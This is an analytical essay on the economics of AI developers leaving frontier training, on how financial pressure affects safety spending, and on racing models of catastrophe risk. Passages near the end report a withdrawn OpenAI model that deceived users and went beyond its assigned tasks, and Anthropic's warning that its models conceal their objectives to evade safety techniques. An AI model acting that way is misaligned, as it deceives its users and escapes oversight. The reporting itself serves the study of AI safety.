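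In China, 01.AI pulled back from training frontier models in January 2025 but continued to train smaller, cheaper ones. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, thought only the largest technology companies could afford to stay at the frontier.

All four were small and competed against companies that could spend far more, which fits the prediction that the firm with the least money leaves first rather than the prediction that the largest does. But the three American companies left before their money ran out, partly because other companies would pay well for their staff. As Wheeler feared, they gave their researchers and technology to dominant firms, although no crash had forced them to.

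### SpaceX becomes a landlord

When SpaceX first disclosed its rental business, in a May 2026 prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), it presented the business as a use for capacity that its own models didn't need. SpaceX wrote that it was training Grok 5, xAI's next model, at its newer site, Colossus II, while selling "select compute capacity" to others. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus I and Colossus II.

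The figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the total for the full three years. The firm commitment was much smaller, because either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Under an amended prospectus, they could give notice only after the first three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. That fits Musk's description of the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel.

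Rental income grew quickly. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the new agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the SpaceX AI division's $2.56 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter the division's revenue was $7.56 billion, though that also included Grok, the social network X and Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion. Its satellite internet business earned $2.37 billion of that, so AI and rockets together contributed only about $0.4 billion.

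By November, Anthropic was paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for compute and Google was paying about $800 million, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026). *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) gives a higher figure for Google, $920 million, taken from SpaceX's filing. According to the filing, Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Using the filing's figure for Google, the two customers pay about $48 billion a year, which would cover roughly three-fifths of SpaceX's capital spending at its third-quarter rate.

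Anthropic's rent for computing capacity, at $3.1 billion a month, comes to $9.3 billion a quarter. That is more than half of its third-quarter revenue and well above its total computing spending in the second quarter. Anthropic must expect to sell far more or to give back some of the capacity.

The rents changed how Musk judged SpaceX's own AI work. According to the Times report, he worried that it was falling behind and told technical staff to focus more on revenue per chip than on test scores. The name he briefly gave an internal chat group referred to selling computing power because SpaceX's own products weren't competitive enough. *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that engineers were warned that wasting chips could get them fired.

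Musk was comparing two uses of the same chips. If SpaceX could rent out a group of chips for $1 billion a year, using them for a Grok project that earned $300 million would effectively cost it $700 million, even if the project's own accounts showed a profit. In September SpaceX disbanded the team behind Grok Imagine's image and video tools and ended an AI tutoring programme.

SpaceX's exit is only partial so far, and it is less clear that the company is giving up frontier training. It moved staff from its Digital Optimus project to Grok's main functions, which looks like an effort to focus on the core model. It also plans to spend $74 billion on new data centres in Texas and Arizona, which it might use to train future versions of Grok and might also rent out.

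### Rents and the value of leaving

Rents can add substantially to a developer's exit value. A data centre that rents for $15 billion a year, the price of Anthropic's original deal, and costs $3 billion a year to run would earn its owner $12 billion a year. If the chips last five years and the interest rate is 10%, those profits would be worth about $45 billion today.

In early December 2026 The Information reported that rental rates for Nvidia's chips were falling and some servers were going unsold. A 30% fall in rates would cut the rent in this example to $10.5 billion. Because running costs would stay the same, the value of leaving would fall by more than 30%, to about $28 billion.

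The effect on the two firms that each burn $20 billion a year for a $100 billion prize follows from the formula that allows for exit value:

quitting rate = (burn + interest on exit value) / (prize − exit value).

| Exit value of each firm | Quitting rate | Average time to first exit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% a year | 2 years 6 months |
| $28 billion | 32% a year | 1 year 7 months |
| $45 billion | 45% a year | 1 year 1 month |

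Once rents have fallen, developers that own chips should be willing to stay longer. Cheaper computing would also help developers that rent, by reducing what they must spend. But owners who see a fall coming would, for a while, be more likely to quit, because they would want to leave before the price dropped. If each firm's exit value will drop from $45 billion to $28 billion over the next year, waiting costs it $17 billion on top of its burn, and its quitting rate would start at about 75% a year.

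SpaceX can't fully protect itself by acting early, because its contracts are too short. If rents fall, Anthropic and Google can threaten to leave unless SpaceX charges them less. Rents would fall further if the developers that own the most chips all tried to rent them out at once, which might happen.

### Who each theory says will leave first

The table applies the theories to the developers as of December 2026. Only the last row includes something that has already begun, and the rest is inference from incomplete accounts.

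| Theory | Comparison | First to leave | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest costs | Operating loss for each dollar of revenue | OpenAI, among the large developers | It may also have the most to gain by surviving |
| Least money | Cash and access to more, compared with burn | A Chinese start-up, then OpenAI | The start-ups need little, and OpenAI can accept a lower valuation |
| Largest size | Computing capacity the firm must keep paying for | Probably Google, or OpenAI or Anthropic among firms that sell only AI | Demand is growing, and contracts they can't cancel could reverse the order |
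| Highest exit value | What the firm could earn by leaving | SpaceX, which has begun a partial exit | It still trains Grok, and rents may fall |

In the third quarter, OpenAI lost $1.35 for each dollar of revenue after stock-based compensation, and Anthropic lost about three cents. That is the best evidence that costs would push OpenAI out first, but it leaves out what a company would gain by outlasting its rivals. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, so it might gain more than anyone if Anthropic or Google stopped competing.

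The size prediction looks the least convincing. Google probably has more computing capacity than any other developer, but it can use it for search, advertising and cloud customers, and its profits make an early exit unnecessary. Demand shrinks in Ghemawat and Nalebuff's model, but OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 2.6 times its level a year earlier.

SpaceX is more likely than OpenAI to be the first large developer to stop frontier training voluntarily, as Intel stopped making DRAM when it had a better business to pursue. OpenAI looks more likely to leave involuntarily, because it depends on new investment and has little to fall back on. If investors would no longer fund it at any reasonable price, a sale or a hiring deal would probably come before bankruptcy, since its researchers would be worth far more to a competitor before they started to leave.

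Share prices could soon provide another test. Décamps and his co-authors predicted that the shares of two firms in a war of attrition would move in opposite directions, and both SpaceX and Anthropic are now publicly traded. But Anthropic is also SpaceX's largest tenant. If Anthropic got into trouble, SpaceX would lose a competitor and about $37 billion a year in rent, so its shares might well fall too.

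## What financial pressure does to a firm's safety spending

Studies of airlines and factories suggest that firms short of money have more accidents, but financially troubled oil companies took fewer financial gambles, contrary to economic theory. There is much less evidence on AI developers, which publish little about their safety spending (the money, staff, computing time and launch delay they devote to making models safer). In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a new model on safety grounds while it was burning tens of billions of dollars a year.

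### Spending that pays off late

Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on tests and monitoring this year, and expects this to save $150 million next year in lawsuits and lost customers. A healthy firm should spend the money. But if the firm has a 40% chance of closing before then, its owners can expect only 60% of the saving, or $90 million, so they would do better not to spend the money.

A firm that expects to survive may make the same cut because it needs the cash sooner. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) add that serious accidents are rare, so managers find it hard to show investors what safety spending has achieved. They cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. US investigators blamed it partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve while managers were under pressure to cut costs. BP was very profitable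 at the time, so firms that aren't in financial trouble can make such cuts too.

Launching a model before the tests are finished is tempting for the same reason, since it brings in revenue sooner and any harm comes later. Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2020), in *Drilling and Debt*, studied 69 oil and gas firms and found that those with heavy debts completed projects early, even though this reduced the projects' long-run value. The indebted firms did this most just before renegotiating their loans. An AI developer about to raise money might similarly rush out a model to impress investors.

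### Gambling with the lenders' money

*Theory of the Firm* (Michael Jensen and William Meckling, 1976) explains why the owners of an indebted firm might want to take a gamble that its lenders would oppose. The owners keep most of the gain if the gamble succeeds, but the lenders bear much of the loss if it fails. Economists call this risk-shifting.

Suppose a developer has $12 billion in cash and owes $10 billion. It can repay the debt and close, or spend all the cash on a training run that has a 30% chance of producing a model worth $30 billion and is otherwise worthless.

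| Choice | Owners get | Lenders get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay the debt | $2 billion | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| Training run succeeds (30%) | $20 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Training run fails (70%) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training run, on average | $6 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion |

The training run loses $3 billion on average, yet the owners gain $4 billion by choosing it because the lenders lose $7 billion. If the developer had no debt, its owners would refuse the run because they would be trading $12 billion for $9 billion.

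Like the loss-making foundry in the earlier example, this developer already has the money to gamble with. Debt would discourage owners who had to put in new money.

### Harm that a firm can't pay for

The public can also bear part of the loss. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that a firm takes too little care if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. If a court orders a firm worth $10 billion to pay $100 billion, the victims won't get the other $90 billion.

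Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm. Better security would cost $200 million a year and halve that chance. It would prevent $500 million of harm a year on average, so it is well worth having. But if the developer is worth $10 billion, its owners can't lose more than that, and the security is worth much less to them:

0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million a year.

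The owners of a developer worth $50 billion would buy the precaution, because it would save them $250 million a year on average, but the owners of one worth $10 billion would not. So a developer whose value fell from $50 billion to $10 billion might drop the precaution, even though an accident would be just as likely and just as harmful.

A financially healthy developer may also spend too little on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing companies. A safer model benefits those companies, but the developer can't charge them for the full benefit, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. The analysis covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. A minimum safety standard raises spending in this model,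 but Tsoy warns that a strict one might make the developer leave the market.

### What a firm with good prospects could lose

A firm that expects large future profits has a strong reason to avoid an accident that could close it. Suppose the indebted developer in the table would earn future profits worth $10 billion today if it survived. Repaying the debt and carrying on would then be worth $12 billion to its owners. The training run would give them a 30% chance of $30 billion, or $9 billion on average, so they would refuse the gamble. In this example, they would refuse it whenever future profits were worth more than about $5.7 billion.

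A shortage of cash and a loss of prospects should therefore have different effects. A developer that is short of cash but has good prospects may cut tests whose benefits come late, but it has no reason to risk the company's survival. If it loses its prospects too, it has reason both to cut those tests and to take that risk. The survivor's prize also counts as a prospect, so a developer that still expects to outlast its rivals has something to protect. It loses that reason for caution if it comes to expect that it will run out of money first.

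### Airlines in good and bad years

Airlines give some evidence of how these incentives work in practice. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents. The link was stronger among the smaller airlines. This doesn't prove that low profits cause accidents, because bad management could cause both. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite a 1997 paper by Dionne and colleagues, which found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth, where the owners had the least left to lose.

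A later study of 133 American airlines complicates this pattern. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that between 1990 and 2007, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal in either direction, according to BYU. Regulators and lenders may watch a failing airline more closely. Managers may also be most tempted to cut corners when a small saving would let them reach a target, as WorldCom's managers hid costs to reach theirs. If so, a newly listed developer near break-even, such as Anthropic, could face more of this temptation than one with enormous losses.

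Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, examined lost or delayed baggage and late flights as measures of airlines' service. Service got worse when airlines were in financial distress, but was better in bankruptcy than in distress. Distressed airlines also priced more aggressively, apparently to bring in customers and money quickly. A company in bankruptcy can stop paying most of its old debts while it reorganises, which may free money for better service. If safety follows the same pattern, the most dangerous period comes before a bankruptcy, while managers are still trying to avoid it. Baggage is only a rough guide to safety, though, because passengers notice missing bags immediately, whereas managers might be able to hide a cut in maintenance for years.

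### Debt and injuries at work

Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to measure the effect of a firm's finances more precisely. Cohn and Wardlaw matched official injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6% higher the following year, and the rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day was 6.5% higher. Injuries rose after debt rose, but not before, so it is less likely that the cost of injuries caused the debt.

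Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed how much cash some firms had, for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 a tax holiday let American companies bring home foreign profits at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008 the credit crisis hurt firms that happened to have large loans falling due. Large changes in the oil price affected how much oil producers could spend on their other businesses. Injuries generally fell when firms had more cash and rose when they had less. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow, which is fairly large, reduces a firm's injury rate by about 8–12%.

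The oil comparison was small, covering 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms, and Cohn and Wardlaw can't rule out other explanations. But something else is unlikely to have produced similar results in three separate events. They also found that a firm's value was 6.1% lower for each standard-deviation increase in its injury rate. If injuries caused that difference, firms short of money were making safety cuts that hurt their own shareholders, which fits a need for immediate cash better than risk-shifting.

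### Why indebted oil companies took less risk

Risk-shifting is hard to test because researchers rarely know how risky a firm's investments are. Oil and gas companies are an exception because they must report how much they spend on exploratory wells, which look for new fields, and how much on development wells in proven ones. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) uses data on 184 firms, in which 26.4% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3% of development wells. A firm could therefore take more risk with its lenders' money by exploring more.

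Gilje found the opposite. On average, firms spent 32% of their investment on exploration and related land. In the most indebted quarter of observations, the share was about a fifth lower, at roughly 25%. In the year before a bankruptcy, it was lower by almost a quarter, although the data included only 16 bankruptcies.

Firms might borrow more because they already plan to take less risk, so Gilje looked at the unexpected collapses in energy prices in 1998 and 2008. The collapses hurt some firms more than others with similar debts because they owned a different mix of oil and gas. In an earlier version of the paper, Gilje reports that the estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44% at the firms hit hardest and from 4% to 18% at the others. The firms hit hardest then cut exploration much more than the others.

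The reduction was greatest among firms with short-term debt, bank loans and strict loan terms. None of the loan contracts limited exploration directly, but a firm that needed its bank to renew a loan had good reason to be careful. Jensen and Meckling had recognised that a manager known for exploiting lenders would pay more to raise money later. Risk-shifting may still happen in other circumstances. Gilje cites a 2008 study by Eisdorfer in which distressed firms invested more when the future was more uncertain, as risk-shifting theory predicts.

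Indebted oil firms drilled fewer exploratory wells, but that doesn't mean they were safer for their workers or neighbours, because a failed well mostly costs investors money. Lenders can make a firm less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that workplaces became more dangerous after firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs. Lenders want their money back, so they have reason to oppose both expensive gambles and safety spending that mainly benefits other people.

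### How AI differs from flying and factory work

An AI developer could be more tempted to cut safety spending than a factory or an airline. Workers may demand higher pay for a dangerous job, and passengers may avoid an airline after a crash. But the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may have no connection with its developer, in which case they can't demand higher pay or take their business elsewhere. Factories and airlines also have long-established safety rules and inspectors, which limit how much these firms can cut.

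Lenders restrained Gilje's oil firms, but they have less influence over AI developers, which have raised much of their money by selling shares. A shareholder with money in many companies may be happy for one of them to take a large gamble. Lenders would also struggle to tell a dangerous training run from a safe one, whereas a bank can see from an oil firm's accounts how many exploratory wells it has paid for. A supplier whose customer has committed to buying computing power has some of a lender's interest in being repaid, but it may also want the developer to train larger models and buy more.

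The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI. Cohn and Wardlaw could estimate a 5.6% difference because injuries are common, at roughly four per hundred workers a year in their sample. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. A developer could cut its precautions for years, see no accident and wrongly conclude that they were unnecessary.

### What developers disclose

Cohn and Wardlaw point out that few companies in any industry track their total safety spending. One that did, the oil driller Patterson-UTI, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, or 7% of its income. American employers must record injuries, so researchers can see some of the results of safety spending even when they can't see the amounts.

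AI developers publish more about their safety precautions than about what those precautions cost. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes stricter isolation of its systems, monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. A developer could keep all of these precautions while halving the staff and computing time behind them.

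Safety budgets would also be hard to compare. Suppose two developers each spend $400 million on security and dangerous-capability tests and $600 million on teaching their models to follow instructions. One counts all of it as safety spending and reports $1 billion. The other counts the training as product development and reports $400 million. Neither figure would include revenue lost by delaying a launch, which could be the largest cost.

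Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or cancel a model if it needed more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, to sound like a normal company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That gives its directors legal room to put safety before profit, but it doesn't require them to spend any particular amount on safety.

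The same budget may also buy less safety over time. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said this might make it less able to measure how well its models are aligned. A developer under financial pressure could therefore need to spend more on safety to maintain the same level of it.

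### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model would also go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. It had been expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

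Before this, OpenAI had stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. In the same month, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So OpenAI, the company with the larger losses, was the one that slowed down. But it had found that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, so the two companies may have been dealing with different dangers.

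OpenAI hasn't said what the delays cost, so these estimates are rough. At the end of September its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. If the new model would have raised that by 10%, each month of delay cost about $400 million, or less than 1% of the $45 billion OpenAI expected to burn in 2026. The training pause could have cost more. OpenAI was on course to spend about $80 billion that year, or $3 billion every two weeks, but most of its work continued, so the pause probably cost far less than $3 billion.

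OpenAI also had products to sell in the meantime. Gangwar notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A scandal could have cost OpenAI much more than the delay. It was seeking money at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, so a 1% fall in its value would have cost shareholders over $10 billion. Business customers also have little use for a model that deceives them and goes beyond its instructions. The delay is good evidence that heavy losses don't automatically lead a developer to release an unsafe model. But OpenAI had a valuable future to protect, which gave it a commercial reason to wait, and it might behave differently if investors lost confidence in it.

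The best-documented complaints about OpenAI's safety spending come from a time when money was easier to raise. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who helped lead that work, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had also squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date in May 2024. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

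Investors were eager to fund OpenAI in 2024, so competition for chips and launch dates explains these episodes better than a shortage of cash does. By 2026 OpenAI's losses were much larger, but its models were also more dangerous, and it had just had a serious security incident. There are too few decisions here to separate the effect of financial pressure from the effects of everything else that had changed.

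### Harm too large to insure

Insurance could reduce the judgment-proof problem if a firm had to insure against all the harm it might cause and careful firms paid lower premiums. For the developer with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, full cover would cost at least $1 billion a year on average. Better security would cut that by $500 million, so the developer would have a financial reason to spend $200 million on security.

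An insurer can also have a wider interest in safety than any one customer. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours. The owner doesn't benefit from that added protection, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does, so it has more reason to encourage the improvement.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that this kind of cover may not exist for a catastrophic AI incident, because no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm, Nolan reports. According to EconoTimes, the company added that insurers may also lack the expertise. If insurers in the example covered only the first $2 billion of harm, better security would reduce the developer's premium by just $10 million a year, far less than the security costs.

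Insurers are already limiting their cover for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Semafor describes a similar shortage of cover for AI developers and reports that Anthropic was to use its own funds to pay part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

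Without insurance, a developer's own wealth largely determines how much of the harm it would have to pay for. Anthropic had more than $120 billion on hand even before its listing in November 2026. It could therefore pay for the $100 billion accident in the example, but not for the harm from the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that its prospectus mentions. A developer that had spent most of its money trying to outlast its rivals couldn't pay for either.

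## How the order of exit changes the risks taken by those who remain

Most models predict that AI developers take fewer risks as their rivals leave. But the total danger also depends on which developers remain and on when the others leave, since a late exit changes less. If the most careful developer leaves and its chips pass to the others, the total danger could rise.

### The number of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) contains the best-known model of racing and safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. Full precautions lower a team's score by one point and remove all danger, while a winner that takes 70% of them has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

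The table applies their formulas to teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's skill is equally likely to be any value from zero to the maximum shown.

| What each team knows | Maximum skill 1, two teams | Maximum skill 1, five teams | Maximum skill 10, two teams | Maximum skill 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
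| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams generally make a race more dangerous, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. More teams can instead reduce the danger when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. Only unskilled teams then take risks, and the winner of five teams is less likely to be unskilled than the winner of a smaller group. But this comparison assumes that the teams in both groups are chosen at random. If the weakest of five leaves, the likely winner is as skilled as before, so the exception gives little reason to regret the exit.

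An exit may also make no difference. Suppose three teams have skills of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and everyone knows it. The leader can take precautions worth only 0.1, the size of its lead, without falling behind, so the chance of disaster is 90%. If the weakest team leaves, the lead and the chance of disaster stay the same. If the second team leaves, the lead grows to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. So if the weakest firm leaves first, as some theories predict, the first exits would do little for safety. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* similarly finds that learning about rivals can reduce the danger if the teams turn out to be far apart in skill, and increase it if they turn out to be close.

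*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also considers the number of competing firms. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects winning to leave it worse off.

Racing can be rational even when the winner should expect a loss. Suppose that success is worth $100 billion to the winner, a disaster costs every firm $100 billion, and the chance of disaster is 60% whoever wins. The winner can expect to lose $20 billion, but a firm that lets a rival win can expect to lose $60 billion, so it is better off racing. If enough firms left, the rest might have time to lower the chance of disaster enough to make winning worthwhile.

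*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives illustrative numbers for this effect. With two labs, each uses 11% of its computing power for research on making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, each uses 50%, and the chance is 75%. With four or five, each uses as much as it can, and the chance is 81%. In this example, going from five labs to four doesn't change the risk, but going from three to two lowers it by 22 percentage points.

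The 75% is an assumption from a published scenario, so only the differences are informative, and they depend on how much the market rewards being first. If a head start improved a lab's odds of winning only half as much, the chance of catastrophe with three labs would fall to 49%, slightly further than it would fall if one of them left.

### When a rival stops

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that each take profits from the other by advancing, but every advance risks a disaster that would ruin both. A firm keeps advancing only as long as the percentage by which the next step would raise its profits exceeds the chance that the step causes the disaster.

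Suppose each firm advances one level a year until it stops, and the disaster rate is 0.05 a year while either is advancing. A firm at level x with a rival at level y gets a share x/(x + y) of a fixed total profit. The rate at which its profits grow as it advances is:

y / [x(x + y)].

When both firms are at level 10, this is 10/(10 × 20), or 5%, so neither wants to go further if the other stops. If the rival stopped earlier, the survivor also wants to stop sooner.

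| Rival | Level at which the survivor stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Still active at level 10 | 10 | 39% |
| Stopped at level 8 | 9.3 | 37% |
| Stopped at level 5 | 7.8 | 32% |

Level 10 is the upper bound that Fudenberg and Koh derive. At that level, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too, so neither has to fear falling behind. The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. In this example it is zero, because such a firm would already have the whole profit and would gain nothing by advancing.

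An early exit helps most because the survivor is then competing against an older technology. If the war of attrition lasts until both firms are near level 10, most of that benefit disappears. But the model doesn't predict early exits here, because a firm that stopped at level 5 would get 39% of the profit, while it could get half by waiting until level 10. Something outside the model, such as a shortage of money, would have to make it stop early.

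In this model, a firm that stops by choice still competes with the survivor by selling what it already has. A bankrupt firm might sell nothing, in which case the survivor in the example would get the whole profit and stop at once.

That result depends on the total profit being fixed, because a rival's exit removes only the incentive that comes from rivalry. If each level also made the whole market 3% more profitable, two active firms would go on to level 25. A lone firm would still stop at once, because 3% is less than the 5% risk. If each level made the market 6% more profitable, a lone firm would never stop.

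Two changes to the model could reverse its reassuring conclusion. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that if several firms at the frontier are more dangerous than one, an exit might lead the others to take more risks, because each further step would then be less risky for them. They also consider a danger that remains after firms stop. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and the next level would add one percentage point to a permanent yearly risk. If that risk is already 5%, the step lowers the value of a firm's future profits by about 10%. If it is already 15%, the step lowers that value by only about 5%, because the firm already expects a shorter future.

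### Secrecy and mistrust

A firm that stops may have to wait before its rival notices. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the interest rate is 10% a year and the disaster rate is 1 a year, which means about a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Even though each firm knows the other is rational, both might race until disaster if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. If news arrives faster than that, at least one firm stops.

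Mistrust makes this much harder. Suppose each firm thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other would ever stop. If news that a firm has stopped takes two years on average to reach the other, rational firms might stop together immediately or might race forever. If it takes 15 months, they always race, because each prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes attractive enough that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most 59%. So a modest improvement in monitoring can do harm, even though a large improvement would help.

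A bankruptcy filing is public, so it leaves little doubt that a developer has stopped. A partial exit like SpaceX's is harder to interpret because the company still trains models and can take back its chips. Rivals would have less reason to slow down. If a developer that nobody expected to stop did leave, the effect could be larger than its size suggests, because the remaining developers might trust each other.

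### Which firms remain

Suppose three developers have independent yearly chances of 1%, 2% and 4% of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 6.9%. This falls to 3.0% if the riskiest developer leaves, but only to 5.9% if the safest leaves. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 26% if the riskiest has left and 46% if the safest has.

When the safest developer leaves, the risk falls so little that a change in the others' behaviour could cancel the gain. If each of the other two became a fifth more dangerous, for instance by taking over the leaver's customers and chips, the yearly chance would be 7.1%, higher than before the exit. If each became a fifth less dangerous because it had one fewer rival, the chance would be 4.7%.

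Nobody knows these chances for real developers, and a developer's reputation for caution may not predict them well. A careful company with the most capable models could be more dangerous than a careless company with much less capable ones.

### Whether careful firms leave first or last

The argument that cautious firms would leave first is based on cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind, for example because delaying a model for more tests gives less cautious competitors a chance to win its customers. In the earlier example with private costs, a firm with other fixed costs of $15 billion would leave more than five years sooner if it also spent $5 billion a year on safety that brought in no revenue.

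Actual differences in safety spending may be too small to determine the order of exit. For example, each month that OpenAI delayed its new model probably cost it less than 1% of its cash burn for the year. A delay of many months would be more serious, since the model could be outdated by the time it comes out.

Safety spending can also pay for itself. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argues that competition can make developers safer if customers want safer systems and can identify them. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual sales and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar. If a reputation for safety increases its sales by 5%, it can spend an extra $1 billion a year on safety without reducing its profit. Companies that let AI agents handle their accounts or computer systems have good reason to pay for reliability, but much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe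 that would mostly hurt others.

Staff may value caution too, though it isn't clear that this keeps careful firms in the race. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought both it and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning but thought the company was trying its best. A developer whose staff joined because they worry about AI could lose them by racing.

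Careful firms might also stay in the race and become less careful. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to hold back potentially dangerous AI, Dawn reported, and would no longer hold it back if rivals were close to matching it. By that reasoning, Anthropic would have a reason to be more cautious again if its closest rivals left the race, but not if a distant one did.

The firms closest to leaving may take the most risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. The players had no lenders to restrain them, unlike the indebted oil companies that explored less. But if struggling developers behave like these players, a quick exit would be safer than a slow one.

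The exits so far don't settle whether caution makes a developer more likely to leave, because a lack of money better explains the exits of small developers such as Inflection and 01.AI. By late 2026 Anthropic, despite its warnings about AI, had stronger finances than OpenAI. That is some evidence against the idea that concern about safety is a handicap, but it comes from a period of rapid growth. If revenue fell short of expectations, safety work with no immediate return would be harder to defend.

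### Where the chips and researchers go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that each lab has its own computing power, which leaves the race when the lab does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed total of computing power among the firms. Their assumption is closer to what happened when SpaceX rented chips to Anthropic and Google.

In a model described by UChicago Harris (2026), giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner. With few firms, the extra resources may also improve safety, because a firm can spend more on it without falling behind, but with many firms they increase the danger. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's authors, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. If firms left the race and their chips went to two or three survivors, the effect would be similar, but nothing would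 guarantee that the survivors spent more on safety.

The effect on safety research also depends on the habits of the companies that receive the chips. Suppose three developers have 100,000 chips each and use 10%, 4% and 1% of them for safety research, or 15,000 chips in total. If the first developer leaves and the other two split its chips equally without changing their percentages, the industry still has 300,000 chips, but the number used for safety research falls to 7,500. If the third developer leaves instead, that number rises to 21,000.

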